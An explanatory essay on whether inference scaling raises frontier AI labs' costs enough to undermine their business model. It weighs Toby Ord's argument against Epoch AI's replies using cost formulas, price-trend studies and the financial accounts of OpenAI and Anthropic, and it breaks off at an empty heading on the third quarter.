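# Does inference scaling undermine the economics of frontier AI labs?

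## How does inference scaling change an AI lab's costs?

Inference scaling means getting better answers from an AI model by spending more computation on each question. It became a commercial matter in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. Until then, the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, had improved their products mostly by spending more on training. Labs pay for training once, but they pay for inference every time a model answers a question. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that this recurring cost upsets the industry's business model. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, accept much of his reasoning but doubt that the added cost will last.

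### The cost of a query

A large language model is a network with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, that are set during training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) across a vast body of writing. In post-training, the lab refines the model, increasingly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference means running the finished model to answer queries. The model produces one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the parameters, so the cost of an answer grows roughly with its length.

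A reasoning model has learned, through RL, to use many tokens on the way to an answer, such as by trying an approach, checking it, and backtracking. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the launch post for o1, reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, while the earlier GPT-4o solved about 12%. Taking the consensus of 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. That 19-point gain over a single attempt came from running the same model up to 1,000 times per problem.

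The cost side fits on one line. If a lab spends F on training a model that then answers N queries, and an average query takes t tokens at a cost of c each, then

average cost per query = F/N + c·t

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and the model answers 10 billion queries over its life. Training then costs 10 cents per query. If inference costs $10 per million tokens, a 500-token answer adds half a cent and a 20,000-token answer adds 20 cents.

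| Length of answer | 10 billion queries | 20 billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 cents | 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 cents |
| 20,000 tokens | 10 + 20 = 30 cents | 5 + 20 = 25 cents |

Doubling the volume nearly halves the cost of the short answer but cuts the cost of the long one by only a sixth, because the long answer's 20-cent inference cost stays the same.

### When longer answers hurt the margin

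Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering a service. Suppose computation is a lab's only direct cost, a million tokens cost it $4, and it sells them for $10. Its gross margin is (10 − 4)/10, or 60%. The margin doesn't depend on t, because a customer who wants 20,000 tokens pays for all 20,000. The lab's risk here is that demand may fall, since someone used to paying half a cent for an answer may not want to pay 20 cents.

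Under a flat subscription, the lab's margin falls as the subscriber uses more tokens. If the monthly fee is S, the subscriber uses T tokens in the month, and each token costs the lab c, the margin is 1 − cT/S. On a $20 fee, 2 million tokens cost the lab $8, which leaves a margin of 60%. At 5 million tokens, the cost is $20 and the margin is zero. At 10 million, the cost is $40 and the margin is −100%.

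A subscriber can cost the lab more without changing their habits. Five hundred questions a month cost the lab $1 at 500 tokens each, but $40 at 20,000 tokens each. Revenue from light users can cover the cost of heavy ones up to a point. For example, if nine subscribers in ten use 1 million tokens and the tenth uses 30 million, the average is 3.9 million and the margin is 22%. A lab can also cap usage or give easy questions less reasoning, though a cap limits the reasoning that made the product better.

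### Ord's argument about the business model

Ord first set out his case in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Selling language models had been much like selling software, with high development costs and a low cost for each extra customer. When the next customer costs less than the average one, a company gains by keeping prices low and growing, and the industry tends to end up with only a few companies. Ord argues that if the next hundredfold increase in computation goes into deployment instead of pre-training, that structure will change and smaller firms may find room. In the formula, c·t would then outweigh F/N, and size would no longer be much of an advantage.

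The Centre for the Governance of AI, a London nonprofit, published a revised version that October as Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). In it, Ord changed the level at which pre-training might stall from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and qualified several of his predictions with "somewhat". He left the passage on the business model almost unchanged.

Both versions also point out that inference scaling reduces the number of tasks a lab's chips can serve. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that the chips needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. If each answer takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks. The lab then pays more per answer and has fewer answers to sell on launch day. Ord thinks the first systems to match people at some job might cost more than the people, at least for a while.

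An appendix repeats the comparison in units of computation instead of dollars. A model with P parameters and D training tokens uses roughly P·D units in pre-training and P·N·t in deployment, where N is the number of queries and t is the number of tokens per answer, plus whatever post-training takes. For a GPT-4-class model, Ord assumes a trillion parameters, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. Deployment then overtakes pre-training at ten billion queries, the same volume as in the example above. The formula omits constant factors, though, and a training token takes about three times the computation of a generated one, so thirty billion is more accurate. Ord believes commercial frontier systems usually pass this point.

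A lab well short of that point can multiply t by ten with little effect on its total costs. Beyond it, ten times the tokens means nearly ten times the total cost. Scaling up pre-training raises c as well as F, because the standard recipe splits a tenfold increase in compute evenly between data and parameters, about threefold each, and a model with three times the parameters costs three times as much to run. This makes the contrast with software less clear-cut than the slogan suggests.

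A lab also can't trade training compute for inference compute without limit. Ord estimates from earlier work at Epoch AI that a tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to 3 to 10 times more pre-training, with the gains often levelling off after a few orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked this against published benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. On a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models with ten times the training reached with 111,300, a factor of about 14, although Ruiloba Portilla's summary gives 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25. In every period the study covers, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens.

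### Inference inside training

Labs also use inference to train new models, which Ord treats as a separate case from serving customers, with different consequences. A lab can have a reasoning model write thousands of proofs or programs, keep the ones that pass a check, and pre-train the next model on them. It can also repeat the cycle by using extra inference to improve a model's answers, training a new model to give those better answers directly, and then applying extra inference to the new model.

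DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero showed that a model can learn from the results of its own inference scaling. In each cycle, its network guided a search through possible moves, the search found better moves than the network alone, and the network was trained to predict those moves. After 40 days of training, the program rated 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. The training moved a great deal of skill into the network, but the best play still required a large amount of inference at every move.

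Inference used to generate training data is part of a lab's fixed costs, F. A lab that spends heavily on it has more to recover, but each additional customer still costs little, so the advantages of size return and are, if anything, stronger than before. It is uncertain whether the full cycle works for language models. Ord wrote in October 2025 that the absence of any visible success so far "should give pause".

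Reinforcement learning (RL) involves a good deal of inference, because the model has to generate answers before they can be scored. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a modest academic experiment with 200 training steps, each using 16 answers to each of 512 problems. The model therefore generated about 1.6 million answers of up to 16,384 tokens each, and all of that inference counts as a training cost.

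### What reinforcement learning buys

Ord argues in later essays that RL improved models mostly by getting them to give longer answers, and less by making them better at a given length. If RL had only made them better at a given length, reasoning models would have cost labs little extra, with a small addition to F and no change in t. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier model he assumes it was built from. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it used, then measured how far below that line the older model fell. That gap is the gain from RL at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from using more tokens.

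On a set of difficult mathematics problems, RL raised scores by 6 percentage points with answer length held equal. Answers up to 30 times longer added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. Length accounted for 63% of the gain on a science test and 92% on a mock version of AIME. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier estimated that RL and length each contributed about half. To represent RL without extra length, they used the reasoning model with its reasoning switched off, but they noted that it still wrote about twice as much as the older model.

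All this rests on one pair of models from one company. Dividing the credit between RL and the extra tokens is also somewhat artificial, because the older model could not have made use of 30 times the tokens without the RL. That hardly matters for costs, since anyone who wants the 28 points has to pay for the tokens. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, guesses that the first round of RL raised total training cost by about 1%, while the headline results needed 30 times the inference, a cost that "can't be made up in volume". With those multipliers, F/N in the earlier example rises from 10 cents to 10.1 cents, while the inference cost of an answer that originally used 500 tokens rises from half a cent to 15 cents.

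### The 10,000-fold estimate

Ord uses two charts from OpenAI's launch post to assess whether a lab could lower its inference costs by doing much more RL, so that the model needs fewer tokens for the same result. One chart plots o1's score on AIME against the computation spent on RL, and the other plots it against the computation spent on inference. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples, and both cover about a hundredfold range.

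Over that range inference lifts the score from about 20% to 80%, which is 30 points for each tenfold increase. RL lifts it from about 33% to 66%, or some 16 points for each tenfold increase. Ord reads the second slope as half the first. A climb of 60 points at 15 points per tenfold step takes four steps, and four tenfold steps make 10,000. So RL has to grow 10,000 times to match what 100 times more inference achieves. (Taken literally, the rounded scores give about 4,300, an early sign of how much the answer moves with small changes in slope.)

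Ord offers two checks. First, a chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL, close to the predicted pace. Second, o3 had about ten times o1's RL and matched o1's results with a third of the tokens, as expected if ten times the RL has the same effect as three times the inference. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third of o3's tokens on two benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence because it fits only if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL, a figure Ord infers from the pattern itself.

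At that exchange rate, RL was still well worth its cost while the amounts were small. Suppose the lab with $1 billion of training, 10 billion queries and answers costing 20 cents in tokens had put $10 million of RL into its model. Raising that to $100 million adds 0.9 cents per query and, by Ord's rule, cuts the token cost to under 7 cents. Raising it again to $1 billion adds 9 cents per query and saves only about 4.5, so the second step pays only if the lab can spread it over more than 20 billion queries. Higher volume therefore helps the largest labs buy shorter answers with training money, but each step costs ten times as much as the one before.

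Ord thinks labs are running out of cheap ways to scale up reinforcement learning (RL). When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that the company now spent as much compute on RL as on pre-training. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the whole training bill by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he judged that other labs had perhaps two more tenfold increases left, and he expected an appreciable slowdown in 2027 or later. After that, he thinks, further gains from scaling will have to come mainly from using more compute at inference.

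### The dispute over the estimate

Jean-Stanislas Denain replied for Epoch AI the same month, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). He agrees that where extra inference can solve a task at all, it often looks like the more efficient thing to scale. He also agrees that RL opens up new tasks largely by making longer outputs useful, and that the resulting cost can't be spread over more users. His main reply on the economics is that the price of any fixed level of capability falls quickly. He also objects, more narrowly, that the 10,000-fold figure comes from slopes read off a few data points, on charts with the numbers removed from the horizontal axis, and that RL methods have probably improved since.

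The complaint about the axes is the weakest. A later version of Ord's essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces an OpenAI chart with relative numbers on the axes that confirm the hundredfold range. The training axis also seems unlikely to measure anything other than RL. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* rejects the idea that it shows total computation, because OpenAI would then have had to train many versions of o1 with badly incomplete pre-training. The shortage of data is a real problem, and outsiders can do little about it.

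Better algorithms matter most, because the slope determines the exponent in the compute required. If RL gained 30 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 15, it would need 100 times the compute rather than 10,000 times, the same as inference. Denain cites *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), whose recipe has a slope more than twice as steep as that of a common older method. That work used far less compute than o1 or o3, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how good OpenAI's early recipe was. Denain suspects it left room for improvement, because RL was then too small a part of the budget to be worth optimising. He also notes that Ord's figures mostly leave out ways of using inference other than longer reasoning, such as picking the best of many attempts. Including them would make the comparison more favourable to inference.

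In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, which took more than 400,000 hours of GPU time, performance follows an S-curve that flattens towards a ceiling. The ceiling depends on the training recipe, and one correction to numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Ord's straight lines are probably the middle of such a curve, as he says. The figure of 10,000 is best read as the rate for that part of the curve, using one company's methods in 2024 and early 2025. It is a poor guide to what a lab would get near the top.

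Newer reports from the labs show the shape of the curve but don't settle how steep it is. Microsoft AI (2026) describes steady gains each time the amount of RL is multiplied, over thousands of training steps, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows the same pattern. Neither compares RL with inference in a way that would test Ord's ratio. Cheng and colleagues found that how well such curves predict later training depends on the training data and the subject tested.

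Meta's post reports that Muse Spark was trained with a penalty on reasoning time. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by reasoning longer, then solved problems with far fewer tokens, and then began to lengthen its answers again as it improved further. A lab can evidently train for short answers when it has billions of users to serve, though the last phase looks more like Ord's account, in which RL works by lengthening answers.

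A rise in t is also less alarming if each answer completes a larger task. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) distinguishes a model that uses more tokens because it is doing a week's work instead of an hour's from a model that costs more relative to a person doing the same job. Only the second makes AI less economical, and Greenblatt, who works at the safety group Redwood Research, suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind. Ord replied that Greenblatt was "on to something" but had perhaps not drawn the right dividing line. In test data from the evaluator METR, Ord had seen cases where newer models were more expensive at their most cost-effective operating point, even per hour of equivalent human work. Greenblatt objected that the data came from cutting models off partway through a task, which understates how well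 they could do on a small budget, and Ord conceded the point.

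## Do falling inference costs outrun the growth in reasoning?

People arguing about inference costs often mean two different quantities. One is the fixed-capability cost, which is the lowest price at a given date of reaching a set level of performance, such as 75% on a particular exam. The other is the cost of using the best available model on the hardest work it can do. Ord is mostly worried about the second, while Denain's reply mostly addresses the first.

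*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of running models on benchmarks by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price of those tokens at the time. Among models on sale between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. At those rates, if an answer from the best model costs 20 cents today, an equally good answer will cost 2 to 4 cents in a year, and an answer from the new record holder will cost between 60 cents and $3.60. The estimate of the rise is based on only seven record holders on the science benchmark and five on each of the other two.

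The two trends are compatible because the last few points on a test can take much more reasoning. If tokens fall to a tenth of their price but the next improvement needs 100 times as many, the best result costs 10 times as much as before.

### What agents cost

METR rates AI agents, models that work through a task on their own with software tools, by their time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. Horizons have grown exponentially for years. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether the cost of using agents for these longer tasks has grown even faster. If it has, the newest agents are becoming less competitive with people on cost even as they become more capable.

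Ord calculates an hourly cost by dividing the cost of running an agent on a task at its time horizon by the hours a person would need. He couldn't use METR's total spending on each model, because METR keeps running a model well past the point where more computation helps. Instead, he used a METR chart that plots time horizon against spending per task on logarithmic axes, where points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line of slope 1. For each model, he found the cheapest of these lines that touched its curve and called the point of contact the model's "sweet spot". He also marked a saturation point, where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

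| | Hourly cost at a cheaper point | Hourly cost near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and he expects practical uses of agents to fall further behind METR's trend.

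The table's figures are probably too high in places, and they are a weak basis for a trend. METR seems to have estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the price of o1, and Ord thinks the true figures could be several times lower. He also compared cost with time horizon and never plotted it against release date. Greenblatt's objection about cutting models off partway also applies. The chart's spending axis shows the limit on each task, and a model may need a high limit to finish a few very long tasks while spending far less on a typical one. Dividing the limit by the time horizon then overstates the hourly cost.

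Epoch AI's Denain notes that every model in Ord's comparison was state of the art at release, so the comparison can't show how much cheaper the same work becomes afterwards. Denain imagines an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model at a cost of $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. That benefits customers who can wait, but a lab that competes by selling the best model faces high initial running costs again with each new release.

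### How the cost of an answer falls

The inference cost of an answer is c·t, where c is the cost per token and t is the number of tokens, and labs try to reduce both. Distillation lowers c. In distillation, a strong model writes solutions to many problems, and the lab trains a smaller model to reproduce the good ones. Each token takes less arithmetic because the smaller model has fewer parameters, and the model doesn't have to discover the reasoning by trial and error.

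Speculative decoding makes a large model cheaper to run without making its answers worse. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass and keeps everything before the first token it rejects. Checking four tokens takes little longer than writing one, because much of the time goes on moving the parameters out of memory. If the large model accepts three drafted tokens on average and adds one of its own, it produces four tokens per pass instead of one. The saving is smaller on a busy chip, where each reading of the parameters already serves many users.

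Long reasoning also takes up memory. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, a model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token so far. This key-value cache grows with the answer, and the larger each user's cache is, the fewer users a chip can serve at once. Engineers can compress the cache or move part of it to cheaper memory. They can also use paged attention, which allocates memory in small blocks as the answer grows instead of reserving space for the longest possible answer.

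Attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to earlier ones, takes more computation as the text grows. Over a 20,000-token answer, full attention makes about 200 million comparisons. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and a limit of 2,000 per token reduces the total to about 38 million.

Labs can also lower t. Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, and models are getting better at solving problems in a single pass, without the long chain of reasoning they used to need. Denain notes that this second improvement may depend on larger models, in which case a higher c would offset some of the saving from a lower t.

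Finally, computation gets cheaper, and Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a given amount falls 30% a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that the gain for inference can exceed the gain in raw chip speed, because inference also depends on memory and on the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

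### How fast it falls

Denain's example uses FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% at high reasoning effort. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million. Tokens fell almost ninefold but cost fell only about threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost about three times as much. All of the saving therefore came from shorter reasoning, and the higher price per token offset a good part of it. A threefold drop in eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold drop per year (3^(12/8)).

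The same case shows why an earlier Epoch AI study of price trends fits reasoning models badly. The study found that the price of reaching set scores had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, and by a factor of 40 a year for GPT-4's level on hard science questions. But the researchers measured price in dollars per million tokens, and their data end in early 2025. By that measure, the FrontierMath result would look like a threefold price rise. The measure can also hide a rise. If a new model's tokens cost a tenth as much but it uses 30 times as many, the measure shows a tenfold fall even though the answer costs three times as much. Denain agrees that the study isn't ideal evidence here.

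Epoch's newer estimate, in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), measures the cost per question instead. It tracks the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, o3 could score 75% in January 2025 for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

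That example works out to more than 80-fold a year, so it is far from typical. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that costs fall about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, slowing to 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that labs may briefly charge a premium for a new level, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, part of the early drop comes from shrinking profit margins, and labs' own costs fell by less.

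Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate falling costs from shrinking markups by looking at open-weight models, whose parameters any company can download and run, so their prices should stay close to cost. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year across all models and 4.6-fold among open-weight ones, which suggests that shrinking markups explain little of the fall. On a mock version of AIME, the figures were 11.7 and 4.7, so competition may explain a factor of 2.5. Cheaper hardware accounts for a fall of about 1.4-fold a year, and better algorithms for roughly threefold. These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval for the 5.3-fold figure runs from 2.4 to 11.5, and the coding data are compatible with no fall.

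*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports less optimistic results. After adjusting for model quality, Zhu finds that the price per token is falling, but the data don't establish a decline in the price per completed task. One reason for the difference may be that Roodman follows the cheapest model at each level, while Zhu covers thousands of models on sale. Many customers don't use the cheapest model that would do the job.

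### What could slow the fall

Benchmarks probably overstate how capable cheap models are. Denain notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle overall but do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so a customer with unusual work may have to keep paying for a larger model. Some models may also have seen the test questions in training. When Zhu excluded the benchmarks flagged for this contamination, the ranking of models barely changed, but the measured rate of price decline changed considerably.

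Denain thinks that a model below some minimum number of parameters is probably too small to be a good general agent, however a lab trains it. Nobody knows what that minimum is. Once labs reach it, they will have to find further savings in shorter reasoning, better software and cheaper chips.

Memory is a more immediate constraint. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Some of that rise may come from chips carrying more memory. Still, long answers fill memory with their key-value caches, and cheaper arithmetic doesn't reduce the cost of memory, which is the chip's most expensive component.

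### From cheaper inference to better margins

In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) uses Epoch's figures to argue that open models threaten the frontier labs less than they appear to, because the labs' own models are getting both smarter and cheaper to run at any given level of capability. GPT-5.6 Luna is an example. But Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 open-weight models made up most of the cheap and middle part of the range on GPQA Diamond, so the labs' models were not the only ones getting cheaper.

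Lower costs raise a lab's margin only if its prices fall more slowly. The lab in the earlier example spends $4 on a million tokens and sells them for $10. Suppose its cost falls fivefold to 80 cents.

| New price per million tokens | Gross margin | Gross profit per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 84% | $4.20 |
| $2 | 60% | $1.20 |
| $1 | 20% | $0.20 |

The lab used to earn a gross profit of $6 on each million tokens. At a price of $2, it keeps its 60% margin but has to sell five times as many tokens to earn the same gross profit. At $1, it has to sell 30 times as many. Epoch's estimates and those of Gundlach and colleagues are based on the prices customers pay, so they are compatible with any row of the table.

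A flat subscription fee, by contrast, stays the same when costs fall. For the $20 subscriber who uses 10 million tokens a month, the lab's cost falls from $40 to $8, and its margin rises from −100% to 60%. If a new model then uses five times as many tokens on the same questions, the cost returns to $40.

The share of savings that goes into more reasoning varies by task. Gundlach and colleagues measured progress with and without adjusting for the cost of running each benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, about half the progress coincided with higher spending. That share was much smaller in coding and mathematics, and on the mock AIME a 10-cent model roughly matched the performance of a $1 model from three months earlier. Even so, the average cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

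A lab's total bill can also grow even as each answer gets cheaper. If the cost per answer falls tenfold and customers ask for 40 times as many answers, spending on inference quadruples. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has been growing about fourfold a year. A lab can afford that growth if its revenue keeps pace.

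## What do the labs' accounts show about their margins?

Until late 2026, outsiders had to rely on executives' remarks and leaked figures to judge whether the labs were keeping the savings from cheaper inference. In January 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, posted on X that the company was losing money on ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month subscription, because people used it far more than expected. That August he told reporters that OpenAI was profitable on inference and would be very profitable overall if it didn't have to pay for training. Both remarks can be true, because OpenAI could lose money on one plan and still profit on inference as a whole.

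Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a related argument the same month on the podcast *Cheeky Pint*, where he treated each model as a separate business. In his invented example, a lab spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024, but also spends $1 billion in 2024 training the next one. The lab reports an $800 million loss that year even though the first model more than earned back its training cost.

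Amodei assumed that serving costs were low enough for a model to be profitable after training costs. A model that brings in twice its training cost is profitable only if its gross margin is above 50%. If a model costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million, a 40% margin leaves $80 million to cover training, while an 85% margin leaves $170 million.

### OpenAI's losses

Ed Zitron, a writer and prominent AI industry critic, argues that labs lose money on inference as well, and that training is a running cost because labs have to keep replacing their models. In November 2025 he published figures, which he said came from internal documents, showing that OpenAI had spent about $8.7 billion on inference on Microsoft's cloud in the first nine months of the year. He calculated from Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue that OpenAI had earned at least $4.3 billion in the same period, about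 half as much.

That minimum was far below the real figure. If it had been accurate, the last three months of 2025 would have had to supply $8.7 billion of OpenAI's $13.07 billion revenue for the year. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) put OpenAI's revenue at about $1.7 billion a month by the end of the year, or about $5.1 billion a quarter, in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis for Epoch AI.

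The full-year figure comes from OpenAI's audited accounts, which Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. According to the summary in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, or a loss of $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. The net loss was larger, at $60.4 billion, mainly because accounting rules count a rise in the value of investors' convertible holdings as a loss.

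These accounts are hard to reconcile with Altman's remark about training. OpenAI would have broken even without research and development (R&D) only if R&D had made up $20.92 billion of its costs. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that it spent about $15 billion on R&D, which would leave a loss of roughly $6 billion. Altman may have been excluding stock awards to staff, which came to $6 billion, some of it for researchers.

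OpenAI's losses have since shrunk relative to its revenue. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, cites a report by the technology news site The Information that OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of around −122%. That is an operating loss of about $7 billion, or $1.22 per dollar of revenue.

### Two margins for one company

An operating loss includes salaries, marketing and research, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI loses money when it answers a question. Two other published figures seem to show this, but they differ widely. The Information reported that OpenAI's "compute margin" had reached 70% in October 2025, while its reported gross margin for the year was 33%.

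Free users account for most of the difference between OpenAI's 33% margin and its 70% compute margin, which counts only paying users. OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference in 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that about $4.5 billion of this went to serving paying users. Subtracting the full $8.8 billion from $13.1 billion of revenue leaves 33%, while subtracting only the $4.5 billion leaves 66%. The remaining gap between 66% and 70% is unsurprising because the 66% covers the whole year and the 70% covers a single month late in it.

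The cost of serving free users can arguably be treated as a marketing expense, since some of them later subscribe. OpenAI appears to have treated it this way at times. Its reported sales and marketing spending rose from $300 million for all of 2024 to $2 billion for the first half of 2025. Sevilla and colleagues explain the jump by supposing that the later figure includes computation for free users.

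The 33% figure is more useful for Ord's argument, though, because longer answers to free users raise the lab's costs without bringing in subscription or token revenue. The 66% still suggests that OpenAI's paying customers as a group comfortably covered the cost of their own inference. OpenAI can also limit what free users get or show them advertisements, which Sevilla and colleagues think could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year.

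### Did GPT-5 pay for itself?

Sevilla and colleagues tested Amodei's idea on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's leading model from August to December 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue by model, so they counted all of the company's sales in those four months.

OpenAI's revenue is estimated at about $6 billion and its inference costs at $4 billion, which gives a gross profit of $2 billion and a margin of about 30%. Staff, marketing and administration costs used up nearly all of that profit. OpenAI had also agreed to give Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, which would have resulted in an overall loss.

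OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before GPT-5's release, and the model earned back less than half of it. At $500 million a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back the full amount, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of four months is somewhat arbitrary. A longer period would include earlier work on reasoning that GPT-5 built on, but some of the $5 billion will have helped later models. Excluding the cost of serving free users raises gross profit to about $4 billion, still less than the $5 billion, if paying users accounted for the same share of inference as in the year as a whole.

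So this model failed Amodei's test because its margin was too low and competitors gave OpenAI too little time to recover the training cost. In the earlier formula, N was small because the model was soon out of date, which made F/N large. A lab with a higher margin could survive the same short product life.

### Anthropic's 85%

Anthropic published far more detailed accounts on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to sell shares to the public. It added third-quarter results a week later. The annual figures are audited, but the 2026 figures are not.

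The Information had earlier reported that Anthropic's gross margin was −94% in 2024, meaning the company spent $1.94 to deliver each dollar of revenue, and about 40% in 2025. After the filing, The Information's Stephanie Palazzolo put the margin at 85% in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion, or 15% of revenue, on serving tokens to customers. The 85% margin is therefore almost certainly what remains after the cost of serving customers and before any research or training costs.

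It also fits the compute bill. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the half-year, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of it served customers. The $2.4 billion is 27%. Most of the other $6.5 billion went on R&D. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for R&D computing, but that is more than the whole compute bill, so it probably includes salaries and other research costs.)

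The filing's own figures suggest that the jump from 40% to 85% reflects a real rise in Anthropic's margin, although a change of definition could in principle explain it. Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers grew 135% in a year, which means it was about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that half was $1.16 billion, so the margin was about 12%. To reach 40% for the whole of 2025, Anthropic would have needed about 50% in the second half. These figures imply a very fast but consistent rise, from about 12% to 50% to 85%.

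The 85% margin still depends on how Anthropic divides its computing costs between serving customers and research. The same chips can do both jobs, and a company about to sell shares has a reason to prefer a high margin. If customers used twice as much compute as Anthropic attributes to them, the margin would be about 70%. The margin would be at its lowest if the entire compute bill were counted as the cost of serving customers.

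| | Computation subtracted from revenue | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Paying users | 70% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Paying and free users | 33% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Customers | 85% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Everything, including research | 45% |

Even after paying for all its research computing, Anthropic kept a larger share of its revenue than OpenAI did in 2025 after paying for inference alone. Before the filing came out, PitchBook (2026) used compute data to estimate a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. That is close to the half-year margin after subtracting the whole computing bill, and far below 85%.

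These figures count against Ord's prediction that serving costs would come to outweigh training costs. Anthropic sells reasoning models and agents that use large numbers of tokens, yet it used well over twice as much computation on R&D and other work as on serving customers. Some of that R&D computation is inference, but inference used for training is a fixed cost, so the company still looks much more like a software business than Ord expected.

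Anthropic is expensive to run for a software business. After R&D, staff and other operating costs, it had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, but it made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, between April and June.

### The third quarter

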